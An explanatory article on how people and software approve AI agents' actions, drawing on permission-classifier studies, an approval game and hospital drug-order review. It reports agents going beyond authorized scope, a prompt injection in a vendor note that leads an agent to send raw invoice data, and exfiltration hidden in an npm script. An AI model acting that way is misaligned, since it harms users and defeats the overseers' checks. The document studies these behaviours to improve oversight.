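The checkers did much better when the researchers added the rule to each request, in a sentence specifying whose files, which environment and which component the agent could touch. For the same recorded actions, miss rates fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and the checkers also blocked fewer authorized actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs.

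| Test of Claude Code's automated check | Bad actions missed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, actions that the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | 8% | 2% |

The percentages from Yang and colleagues are based on only 24 unauthorized actions for Claude Code, and the classifier's verdicts varied between runs. In three runs on the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a hurried user's instructions often won't be.

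### What the person adds to the software

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, software blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers refused 143, but the software had also blocked all but 6 of those. Adding human review to the software would therefore have raised the total stopped to 943, or 89.6 percent.

People caught 6 of the 116 commands the software missed, or about 5 percent. They refused 13.6 percent of the commands overall, so they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes were independent of the software's. The commands the software missed were apparently harder for people too. A person would have to answer every prompt to catch those 6.

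A person could make the result worse if the software passes on the actions it would block and accepts the person's answer as final. In the earlier example of 10 bad actions in 10,000, the software would block about 8 of the bad ones and 40 good ones at the error rates Anthropic measured on real sessions. A person who reviewed only those 48 would see one bad action in six, instead of one in 1,000. But if that person caught only 13.6 percent of the bad ones, as the testers did, 7 of the 8 would go ahead. People might well do better with such a short queue, but nobody has tested it. Until someone does, it seems safer to have the agent look for another route first, as Claude Code does, and ask the user only when it can't find one.

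The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, so recognizing them did not require knowing what anyone had intended. Asking a person should help much more when only the user knows what was intended. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, the user could have settled most of the cases where the software failed by answering a question such as "Only your own files?" *Overeager Coding Agents*, another 2026 benchmark, also suggests that statements from the user matter. In that benchmark, removing the user's statement of consent from otherwise identical tasks raised the share of Claude Code runs that went out of scope from 0 to 17.1 percent.

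The person who gave the instruction has this advantage, but a colleague who approves on their behalf may not. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three outside judges assessed whether the user had authorized each of 106 changes that agents might make in office tasks. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, almost a quarter. A central team that handles an organization's approval requests will probably have the same difficulty.

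The software's own ratings can help identify which actions to ask the user about. Codex rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, Codex rated 30 unauthorized actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk, but still approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that they were small or reversible. An action that looks harmless but poorly authorized is worth asking the user about, because the user can often answer in a second.

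### When to ask during a long task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of approval as a problem of saving time. They watched eight people supervise agents and repeatedly saw the same sequence. A person looks at the result, goes back through the steps to find the first mistake, corrects it, and waits while the agent redoes everything from that point. Frequent checks use up time when nothing is wrong, but infrequent ones leave more work to redo after a mistake.

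Suppose that step i is the last one known to be correct and that the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

C is the time to check the result at step j, and V is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. The sum runs over each step m between i and j at which the first error could occur. D is the time to inspect the steps up to m, F is the time to explain the correction, and R is the time for the agent to redo steps m to j. The probabilities come from the agent's success rate at each step. A program works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the j with the lowest total.

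Suppose that in a two-step task, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 20. F doesn't affect the choice, because someone has to explain each error no matter when it is found. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the formula gives about 21 seconds for a single check at the end and 28 seconds for a check after each step. If each step succeeds only half the time, checking after each step is faster, at about 90 seconds compared with 103 for a single check.

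The researchers tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents as they shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With a single check at the end, the average task took 265 seconds. Checks timed by the model cut that by 13.5 percent, to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They shortened tasks by about 29 percent when the error came early, but the extra checks made tasks 4.5 percent longer when it came late.

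This model measures harm only as lost time, so deleting the only copy of a folder counts as a few seconds of rework. The model also assumes that people recognize an error when they check, and six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's success rate. Their schedule is best suited to keeping ordinary work on track.

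For rare but serious harm, a simpler comparison is more useful. A request is worth making if:

probability that the action is bad × chance that the person catches it × harm > cost of asking

If a request takes 10 seconds, one action in 1,000 is bad and the person catches 13.6 percent of bad ones, asking is worthwhile only when a bad action would waste more than about 20 hours of work. If software already checks every action and the person adds only 6 catches in 1,053, the threshold rises to nearly 490 hours. Both thresholds would be higher if the person also refused good actions. But when one action in ten is bad and the person would catch half of them, as might happen with an ambiguous instruction, asking is worthwhile if a bad action would waste little more than three minutes. There is therefore good reason to ask about unclear instructions and losses that nobody could repair, but little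 reason to ask about routine commands.

### Counting the approvals an agent needs

A team that wants fewer approval requests also needs a way to measure progress. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how many consequential actions an agent can take without approval while its security rules still hold. Its two metrics are the number of approvals needed across all the tasks the agent completes and the share of tasks it completes with no more than a given number of approvals.

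Labeling each piece of an agent's data as trusted or untrusted, and public or private, can reduce the number of actions a person must approve. Software tracks the labels as the agent combines data, and allows an action without approval if fixed rules permit it for data with those labels. In one study using OpenAI's older o3-mini model, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed about 48 approvals on a standard set of tasks. Adding the labels and rules cut this to about 32 without reducing the number of tasks completed. The researchers' own agent, which takes the rules into account when planning, completed 59 percent of the tasks without any approvals, compared with 24 percent for the agent that asked about every consequential action.

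Their agent can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email lists ten chores, the user can vouch for the email once and avoid ten separate requests. But a user who vouches for it carelessly approves all ten actions at once.

The measure counts how often the agent asks and assumes that people answer correctly, though the tester study gives little reason to believe they do. It also covers only prompt injection. An agent that misreads a trusted instruction and deletes the wrong folder may break no data rule, and would score as fully autonomous. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can replace human approval as a defense against attacks, but not as a check on the model's ordinary mistakes.

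### Drug orders that no pharmacist reviews

Many hospitals approve some drug orders automatically through autoverification, in which software releases an order without a pharmacist's review. Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification* reports that 51.6 percent of US hospitals used it in 2016 and 73.4 percent in 2023. Those figures include any hospital that uses the feature at all, and most orders still go to a pharmacist. Beyond the usual exceptions to pharmacist review, the Joint Commission's *Medication Dispensing* prohibits hospitals from automatically releasing selected drugs as a blanket practice.

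A working group of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists found little evidence on whether wider use would be safe. Regulators want evidence before they allow it, but hospitals can't gather that evidence without the regulators' permission.

The Mayo Clinic found a partial solution to this problem. Ojha, Anderson and colleagues wrote rules for ten common drugs, including acetaminophen, laxatives and potassium chloride (*Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, 2024). For five days in 2022, software applied the rules to 13,404 orders without showing anyone the results, while pharmacists reviewed the same orders as usual.

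The software would have released 7,388 (56 percent) of the 13,133 orders that pharmacists accepted, and 105 (39 percent) of the 271 that they changed or stopped. Most of those 105 look minor. Pharmacists had changed the timing in 51 cases, and in 19 the software had detected a duplicate order but kept the other copy. The researchers found no significant safety concern in any of the 105.

They also report that pharmacists had accepted 98.6 percent of the orders that the software would have released, but pharmacists accepted 98.0 percent of all the orders, so releasing orders at random would have scored almost as well. The review of the 105 disagreements is much stronger evidence. Even so, the study used pharmacists' decisions as the standard of correctness, and pharmacists passed a quarter of the orders in four seconds or less. An error that both the pharmacist and the software missed would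 not appear in the results. Since the software released nothing, the study also can't show what would have happened to patients.

Some Chinese hospitals already let software release orders. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a system in which prescriptions that satisfy the software's rules go straight to pricing and dispensing, and only the others get further review. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes a more cautious arrangement for inpatients. A pharmacist sorts the software's true alarms from its false ones, and the pharmacist who dispenses the drugs then checks all the orders, including those that raised no alarm.

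Agent developers could copy both safeguards. They can run an automated check silently alongside human approvers before it controls anything, and have someone examine each disagreement, as Ojha and colleagues did. Once the check takes effect, they can have people review a random sample of the actions it allowed, since any bad actions it missed will be among them.

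## Showing the instruction and the current state beside the plan

An order for metformin, a diabetes drug, at the usual dose looks correct even if the doctor meant to pick metronidazole, an antibiotic with a similar name, or had another patient's record open. A reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing the order with the patient and the reason for treatment.

An agent's command to delete a folder can be correctly typed and still be wrong if the folder has no backup, if the user asked only for a list of large folders, or if the agent is connected to the live server instead of a test copy. The approval request should therefore show what the user asked for and the current state of the system the action will change.

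### What a pharmacist looks up

To judge an order, a pharmacist needs to know who the patient is and several facts about them. Each has a rough counterpart in an agent's work:

| What the pharmacist checks | What it can reveal | Counterpart for an agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A good order for the wrong person | The exact folder, server, account or recipient, and whether it is live or a test copy |
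| Weight | A dose too large for this patient | How many files, database rows or people the action affects |
| Kidney function | A normal dose that this patient can't clear | Whether anyone could undo the action, and the age of the last backup |
| Allergies | A drug known to harm this patient | Standing prohibitions, such as a folder the user has said never to touch |
| Other drugs | An interaction or a duplicate | Other programs that use the target, and what the agent has already changed |
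| Reason for treatment | A drug that fits none of the patient's conditions | The user's instruction, in the user's own words |

The comparison between kidney function and a recent backup is the loosest, but both facts help a reviewer judge the risk of harm. Healthy kidneys remove many drugs before they build up to a harmful level, and a recent backup lets a team recover from a bad deletion.

Some of these facts go out of date quickly. The alert in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* showed doctors the patient's level of creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), its recent trend, and the ordered drugs that the alert concerned. An agent may find at nine o'clock that nobody is using a database, then at eleven propose deleting it. The software should repeat the check just before asking for approval, or at least show when the check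 took place.

### Acting on the wrong patient

A doctor who enters an order in the wrong record often notices within minutes, cancels it and enters it again for the right patient. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) turned this sequence into a measure called retract-and-reorder. Software searches the order log for orders that a clinician placed for one patient, cancelled within 10 minutes and placed for a different patient within the next 10. The researchers phoned the clinicians soon after 223 such events and confirmed that 170 of them (76 percent) were wrong-patient orders.

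By this measure, clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders on the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, which describes Adelman's research, puts the rate at 58 per 100,000 orders and reports that one inpatient in 37 had an order meant for someone else. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine wrong-patient orders a year at an average hospital.

Retract-and-reorder misses every wrong-patient order that the clinician doesn't notice, and those are the most dangerous. The count can therefore fall because fewer clinicians make the mistake or because fewer notice it.

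The method can find other slips too. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 21.4 million orders from one year at a large health system. It found 11,537 orders that clinicians had quickly moved to another patient, and 112,114 that they had re-entered for the same patient with a detail changed, such as the dose. Clinicians had probably just changed their minds about some of the second group. A company could search its agents' logs in the same way for actions that a user approved, quickly undid and then repeated on a different folder or server.

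Adelman and colleagues used the measure in a randomized trial between December 2010 and June 2011, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm them. A second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the screen would open. A third group used the ordinary screen. Compared with the ordinary screen, clicking to confirm lowered the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 percent, and typing the details lowered them by 40 percent. The uncertainty ranges, 2 to 28 percent for clicking and 29 to 50 percent for typing, do not overlap.

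Both screens showed the same facts, but a clinician can click without reading them, whereas typing the patient's initials requires finding out whose record is open. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that near misses fell by 35 percent after one department introduced a similar typing step. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reports that clinicians there said the step made them aware of a wrong selection before the software flagged it.

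A photograph may achieve much of this without any typing. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) covers 2.56 million orders in a Boston emergency department that had begun photographing patients at registration. Retract-and-reorder events occurred in 133 per 100,000 orders when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record, and in 186 per 100,000 when it did not. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of such an event were 43 percent lower with a photograph.

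The hospital did not choose at random which patients to photograph. The sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph, but clinicians also made fewer wrong-patient errors with them, so this difference would make photographs look less effective than they were. The trend over time gives more reason for doubt. In the year after the campaign began, the share of orders with a photograph rose by about 26 percentage points. If photographs prevented 53 events per 100,000 orders, the department's overall rate should have fallen by about 14 per 100,000, but the reported trend amounts to a fall of only about 2.

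A later trial, which Montefiore Einstein lists as randomized, is better evidence that photographs help. Adelman's team compared no photograph with a photograph at the side of the record, a photograph in a pop-up that the clinician had to click, and both together. *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US health research agency AHRQ, reports that all three arrangements significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. The pop-up did no better than the side photograph, and Adelman judged that adding it was probably not worth the alert fatigue.

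Limiting how many records clinicians can open at once has worked less well. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), a trial of 3,356 New York clinicians, randomly limited half of them to one patient record at a time and let the others open up to four. Over 4.5 million ordering sessions, the rate of wrong-patient orders was 90.7 per 100,000 sessions with the limit and 88.0 without it, not a significant difference. But clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66 percent of their sessions, so the trial was a weak test of the limit.

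US guidance has since stopped advising that clinicians be limited to one open patient record, and now strongly recommends patient photographs. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, explain that clinicians had worked around the limit by using colleagues' logins or giving orders verbally. A company that forbids programmers from supervising several agents at once might see similar workarounds.

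For agents, the nearest equivalent of a photograph is a marker that the approver recognizes without reading, such as a red band on every request that affects the live system. Distinct names may also help. When a newborn unit replaced names like "Babygirl Jackson" with names like "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent, according to Columbia's account. An approver could similarly confuse two servers called "db-prod-1" and "db-prep-1".

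These studies all tested people writing orders, not pharmacists reviewing them. An approver who gave the agent its task is like the person writing the order, because they know which target they meant and only have to notice that the agent picked a different one. A colleague approving on the user's behalf can't notice this unless the approval request also shows the intended target.

### Comparing the action with the reason for it

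Most prescribing software checks for interactions, allergies, duplicates and unusual doses, according to *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*. Those checks won't catch a safe dose of the wrong drug, but stating the reason for treatment, which clinicians call the indication, often exposes the error. Gordon Schiff, a physician who studies medication safety, and others have pressed for prescriptions to include the indication. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Overcoming barriers to indications-based prescribing* describes the proposal as a sixth "right" of safe medication, after the right patient, drug, dose, time and route.

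At a Chicago hospital, William Galanter and colleagues built an alert that compared the drug a doctor ordered with the patient's recorded conditions. If the order was for metformin and the patient had no record of diabetes, the software offered diagnoses that would justify the drug. The doctor could add one to the record, dismiss the alert or cancel the order.

A mismatch can mean that the doctor chose the wrong drug, that the doctor opened the wrong record, or that the order was right and the record was incomplete. In this hospital, the cause was nearly always an incomplete record. Galanter, Falck and Burns (2013), in *Indication-based prescribing prevents wrong-patient medication errors in computerized provider order entry (CPOE)*, found that the alerts prevented about one wrong-patient error per 4,000 alerts. Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug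 Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry*, looked for orders that doctors had dropped after an alert and replaced within five minutes with a similarly named drug. Two clinicians then checked the patient's chart to see whether the first drug could have been intended. They confirmed 176 errors in 127,458 alerts, or about one in 720.

Of the 176 errors, 100 involved two forms of the same drug, fluticasone. More alarmingly, in 16 cases a doctor who wanted metoclopramide, a nausea drug, had started to order metoprolol, a heart drug. Of the 39 pairs of names that doctors confused, 36 were not on the most widely used list of confusable drug names. The reason for treatment can therefore reveal mix-ups that are missing from that list.

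A larger follow-up gave a less clear result. *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) covers two health systems that introduced such alerts. After they did, the number of orders that doctors dropped before signing and then placed for another patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000. Lambert counts each of these as an error caught. The researchers also expected doctors to sign, cancel and move fewer orders to another patient, because the alerts would catch errors earlier, but that number did not change. The alerts may have caught errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or they may have led doctors to drop orders for other reasons. The study can't show which, because neither measure includes the errors that nobody noticed.

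Schiff's group also designed a prototype in which the doctor first enters the reason for the prescription. The software then suggests drugs and doses that suit the patient's allergies, kidney function, weight and other drugs. In *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems*, Garabedian, Wright and colleagues (2019) had 32 clinicians work through eight invented cases, half with the prototype and half with their usual software. They made errors in 5.5 percent of orders with the prototype and 29.7 percent with their usual software, and the prototype was also faster.

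That gap overstates the effect of the reason alone, because the prototype also filled in most of the order and its designers had prepared its suggestions for the test cases. Participants mixed up similar names once with the prototype and three times with the usual software, too few errors to show a difference.

Hospitals have sought for decades to have clinicians record the reason for each order. Even when the researchers asked for the reason, clinicians using the commercial systems included it in only about 61 percent of orders. A person using an agent normally starts by typing the reason, so the approval software already has it in the user's own words and only needs to show it beside the action.

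The hospital alerts worked best for drugs with few legitimate uses, and the same probably holds for actions. A request to fix a spelling mistake gives no reason to open a file of passwords, so a mismatch is a strong warning, but a request to "tidy up the project" could justify almost any deletion. Yang and colleagues found with automated checkers that most unauthorized actions broke limits the user had never stated. Showing the instruction will remind the person who wrote it of those limits, but won't reveal them to anyone else.

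### A game with 409,000 decisions

In a browser game published in 2026, players approved or denied a series of agent commands against the clock, and lost points for approving threats or blocking safe commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs of the game, with 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about a third of the threats. In 7 percent of cases, players approved every command, and about a third of runs ended with a negative score.

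Of the players, 35.2 percent caught every threat, but only 20.8 percent did so while blocking at most one safe command in five. The rest of those who caught every threat managed it partly by refusing far more commands, which reflects a lower threshold for refusing and not necessarily better judgment.

Miss rates varied by type of threat:

| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
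| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task | Displaying the file that holds cloud passwords | 35.0% |

A command to delete the whole disk is dangerous on almost any computer, and the danger is visible in the command itself. The threats that players missed more often tended to depend on facts outside the command, such as what the task required or who owned the address that would receive the data. The destructive commands are also notorious among programmers, which may explain part of the difference.

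Of the game's 37 threats, players missed `npm run analyze` most often, approving it 64.7 percent of the time. npm is a tool for managing and running JavaScript projects, and this command runs whatever is stored under the name "analyze" in a project file called package.json. Usually that is a harmless program that measures which parts of the code take up the most space.

In the game, the stored command ran the usual program and then sent its output to an outside server. The agent's log, just above the approval prompt, showed the stored command in full, after a line in which the agent described the analyzer as already set up in the project. Nearly two thirds of players approved the command even though the information they needed was on the screen.

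Two other commands also hid a threat behind a familiar script name. Players missed these three commands in 52.5 percent of 9,482 decisions, compared with 28.4 percent for the game's other attacks that send data out or run outside code.

The author suggests that players did not read the log closely. Some may have read it and taken the outside server for an ordinary reporting service, since the script sent it a report on the code but no passwords. No version of the game put the stored command in the prompt, so the results can't show how many more players would have caught the threat there. They do show that a designer can't count on people to find a fact just because it is nearby.

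An approval request could replace the short name with the command that will run, and add that the agent changed it four minutes ago. That may not be enough, because an agent could instead plant harmful code in another file that the script calls, as a commenter quoted by scalex.dev pointed out. So the software should also list any files the agent has changed that the command will run, as far as it can trace them.

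Missing facts also led players to refuse harmless commands. They blocked the deletion of `dist/`, a folder containing only files that the next build would recreate, 45 percent of the time. They blocked a command that pointed npm to the company's own package server 59 percent of the time. A note saying what the folder held or who owned the server might have prevented many of those refusals. Unlike sterner wording, showing the current state could reduce both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals.

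Players split almost evenly on a command to display `~/.zshrc`, a personal settings file, with 45.9 percent approving it. Only some programmers keep passwords in that file, so neither answer is right for everyone. Software could search the file for text that looks like a password and report any matches to the approver without showing the password to the agent.

The game's overall miss rate is a poor measure of how people would do in real work. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them. Both conditions should help people catch more threats, and Anthropic's testers, who had neither, missed a far larger share. On the other hand, players had to hurry, had no project of their own at stake and had volunteered for a game. Miss rates rose toward the end of runs, which could be because players were tired or were rushing to score before time ran out. The differences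 between types of threat are more informative than the overall rate, because players faced all the types under similar conditions.

### What to show, and what it costs

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example wants to delete the old exports folder. The approval request could show:

- **Instruction:** "Clear out unused files and update the backup script," as the user typed it, with any limits the user set earlier.
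- **Target:** the folder's full path, on the live server.
- **Command:** what will actually run, with any script names replaced by their contents.
- **Size:** 214 files, the newest from yesterday.
- **Other users:** a reporting program read from the folder at 2 a.m.
- **Recovery:** no backup since March.
- **Data leaving the computer:** none.
- **Not checked:** whether programs on other servers use the folder.

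The newest file and the 2 a.m. reading show that the folder is still in use. The software should look up these facts itself, because an agent can report them wrongly. It should also list what it could not check, or the approver may assume that anything not mentioned is safe.

Every added fact takes time to read. The emergency department paper reports that typing the patient's identity added 6.6 seconds to each session in Adelman's trial. If about 90 in every 100,000 sessions would otherwise have had a wrong-patient event, as in the later New York trial, the typing took clinicians roughly five hours for each event it prevented. It may also have prevented errors that nobody would have noticed, but a photograph that requires no action takes almost none of the clinician's time.

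If an approver took 10 seconds to read a full list of facts, reading the lists for 50 requests would take more than eight minutes. Few people would keep reading that carefully, and they could easily skip a warning about a missing backup among seven lines that rarely matter. Neither the hospital trials nor the game varied the number of facts on the screen, so they don't show at what point adding more starts to hurt.

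A reasonable rule is to show a fact only when it could change the approver's decision. For a deletion, approvers need to see what will be deleted, who else uses it and whether it is backed up. For an email, they need to see the recipients and attachments, but not the backup status. Other facts can be one click away, as a patient's chart is for a pharmacist.

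## Choosing how to lay out the plan

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the amount of information shown at the decision as one of six choices in designing an approval step. The arrangement of that information also matters, because two requests containing the same facts can take very different amounts of work to review. A list of twelve steps may include the one that makes a plan dangerous, but the approver has to notice it and connect it with the action awaiting approval at the bottom of the screen.

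*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in one vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the email tool, and the file name is ordinary. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. The paper calls this a cumulative violation. Unlike a local violation, such as an email to a prohibited address, it is not visible in the action itself.

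The request might read as follows in seven common layouts. Most of the wording is illustrative.

| Layout | What the approver reads | What the approver has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | "Send the report to the auditor" | What the report contains, and what limits the user set |
| Exact tool arguments | The email tool, the auditor's address, report.csv | The same, except that the file and address are now certain |
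| Full log in time order | "Summary totals only", then every step, including one that selected raw rows | Which steps matter to this email |
| Flowchart | Read invoices → reconcile → create report → send | Whether the agent did each step properly |
| Cited summary | "The agent reconciled the invoices and created a report", with links to the evidence | Whether the evidence supports the sentence, and what the sentence omits |
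| Checklist | Requirement: totals only, with a mark for met, unmet or unknown. Assumption: the auditor wants one file | Whether the mark is right |
| Consequence | "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and this email would send it to the auditor | Whether that breaks the user's limit |

### One request on four screens

Hossain and colleagues tested four of these layouts with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one layout to make 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke a limit the user had set. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

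The simplest screen showed only a short description of the action. A second added the exact tool arguments. A third also included the user's original instruction and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps.

The last screen was the researchers' own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It opens with the user's instruction, quoted exactly. Below that, it shows the file's history beside a card with the exact tool, attachment and recipient. It states the consequence just above the buttons and highlights the steps that support that statement so the approver can open and check them.

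| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People refused more good requests when the screens showed more information, so part of the improvement could come from people being readier to refuse. But their sensitivity, calculated with the formula given earlier, also rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the ledger. If the short-description group had become as ready to refuse as the ledger group without judging any better, it would still have approved about 43 percent of the unsafe requests. Better judgment therefore seems to account for more than half of the drop from 55.0 to 24.2 percent.

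Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from adding facts. The rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the ledger. The study can't show which of the log screen's additions helped, because the user's instruction and the history of steps appeared together. The instruction takes one line and the history may take twelve, so it would be useful to know how well people do with the instruction alone.

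The log and the ledger contain the same facts. In the invoice example, the log already includes the step in which the agent selected raw rows, and the ledger only connects that step to the file and the email. The researchers also left out of the ledger any verdict on whether the email broke the user's limit. If they had included one, people could have followed it without understanding the request, and the comparison would no longer have isolated the effect of the layout.

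That effect is uncertain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for the type of task, its length and other factors, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Only 20 people used each screen, so a few unusually careful or careless volunteers could have produced much of the gap. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

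The ledger's effect on good requests is just as unclear. People approved 103 of 120 with the ledger and 105 with the log, and after adjustment the plausible range ran from 10.9 percentage points fewer approvals with the ledger to 7.5 more. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger, and the evidence for this is a little firmer because the plausible range just excluded zero. People rated both screens about equally tiring, and much more tiring than the short description.

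The ledger's largest apparent advantage was in 12-step tasks, where people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with it and 20 of 60 with the log. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a file that passed through several intermediate versions, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. But 7 of 30 (23 percent) is close to the ledger's overall rate. The gap closed because people approved fewer unsafe requests than usual with the log, and with only 30 decisions per screen, this could easily be chance.

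### How software works out the consequence

The volunteers saw correct statements the researchers had prepared. In real use, software has to find the consequence before anyone can read it. The ledger relies on a monitor that records each tool call, its arguments and its effects, and never uses the agent's own description of what it did.

The monitor tracks lineage, meaning which files came from which. When the agent writes a new file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

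lineage(z′) ⊇ lineage(z₁) ∪ … ∪ lineage(zₖ)

This rule is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it. In the invoice example, report.csv has the raw rows as an ancestor, but so would a correct file of totals, since the agent has to add up the rows to make it. The monitor therefore also has to compare how the agent made the file with the user's limit.

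Before a consequential action, the monitor predicts the effect and returns one of three verdicts. If the record is too incomplete to judge, the verdict is "unknown". If the record is complete and the effect would break the user's limits, the verdict is "violation". Otherwise it is "allowed". Hossain and colleagues tested these verdicts on 240 scripted requests:

| Requests | Violation | Allowed | Unknown |
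|---|---|---|---|
| 120 that broke a limit | 107 | 7 | 6 |
| 120 that were acceptable | 5 | 113 | 2 |

The monitor detected 95 percent of the local violations and 86 percent of the cumulative ones. The 240 requests were variations on only 24 pairs of scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 240 separate cases would.

Removing any part of the monitor made it recognize fewer violations. Without links between files, it recognized 60 percent of the cumulative violations, and without memory of earlier events, it recognized 20 percent. Without access to the user's limits, it could judge only whether an action seemed sensitive in general. It then recognized 37.5 percent, and its false alarms rose from 4 to 12.5 percent of acceptable requests.

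The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs with malicious content, an agent built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B carried out a forbidden action 52 times without the block and 6 times with it. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with the block, compared with 104 without it. Results for a second small model were similar.

Real tools may not report everything they do. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the monitor recognized 63.8 percent of cumulative violations, and agents finished only 76.7 percent of harmless tasks because the software blocked every "unknown" case. The researchers suggest sending those cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. This seems a good use of an approver, who may know what a file contains even when the software can't determine it.

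Nobody has yet tested the screen and the monitor together. Suppose people catch 75.8 percent of the violations the monitor detects, as they did in the study, and none of the rest. They would then catch about 68 percent overall, the same as with the plain log, which doesn't need software to find the violation first. This assumption is pessimistic, because approvers can still open the history and find a problem themselves. But it shows that an imperfect monitor could erase the ledger's small advantage, even if no attacker tries to make the statement false.

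### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

The remaining layouts in the table come from research on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the second and third studies, people judged finished answers to questions, so those results apply most directly to approving a completed task.

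In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once with the standard screen, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. This happened to six people. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. On another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the cart had only two of them.

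The participants found the list long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One participant noticed that the agent had not used the official website, but still decided to trust it.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter layouts by hand. The flowchart showed the main actions in sequence. The cited summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots. The checklist had one list of requirements the answer had to meet and another of assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest passes. People could open the full list of steps in every layout.

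| Layout | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

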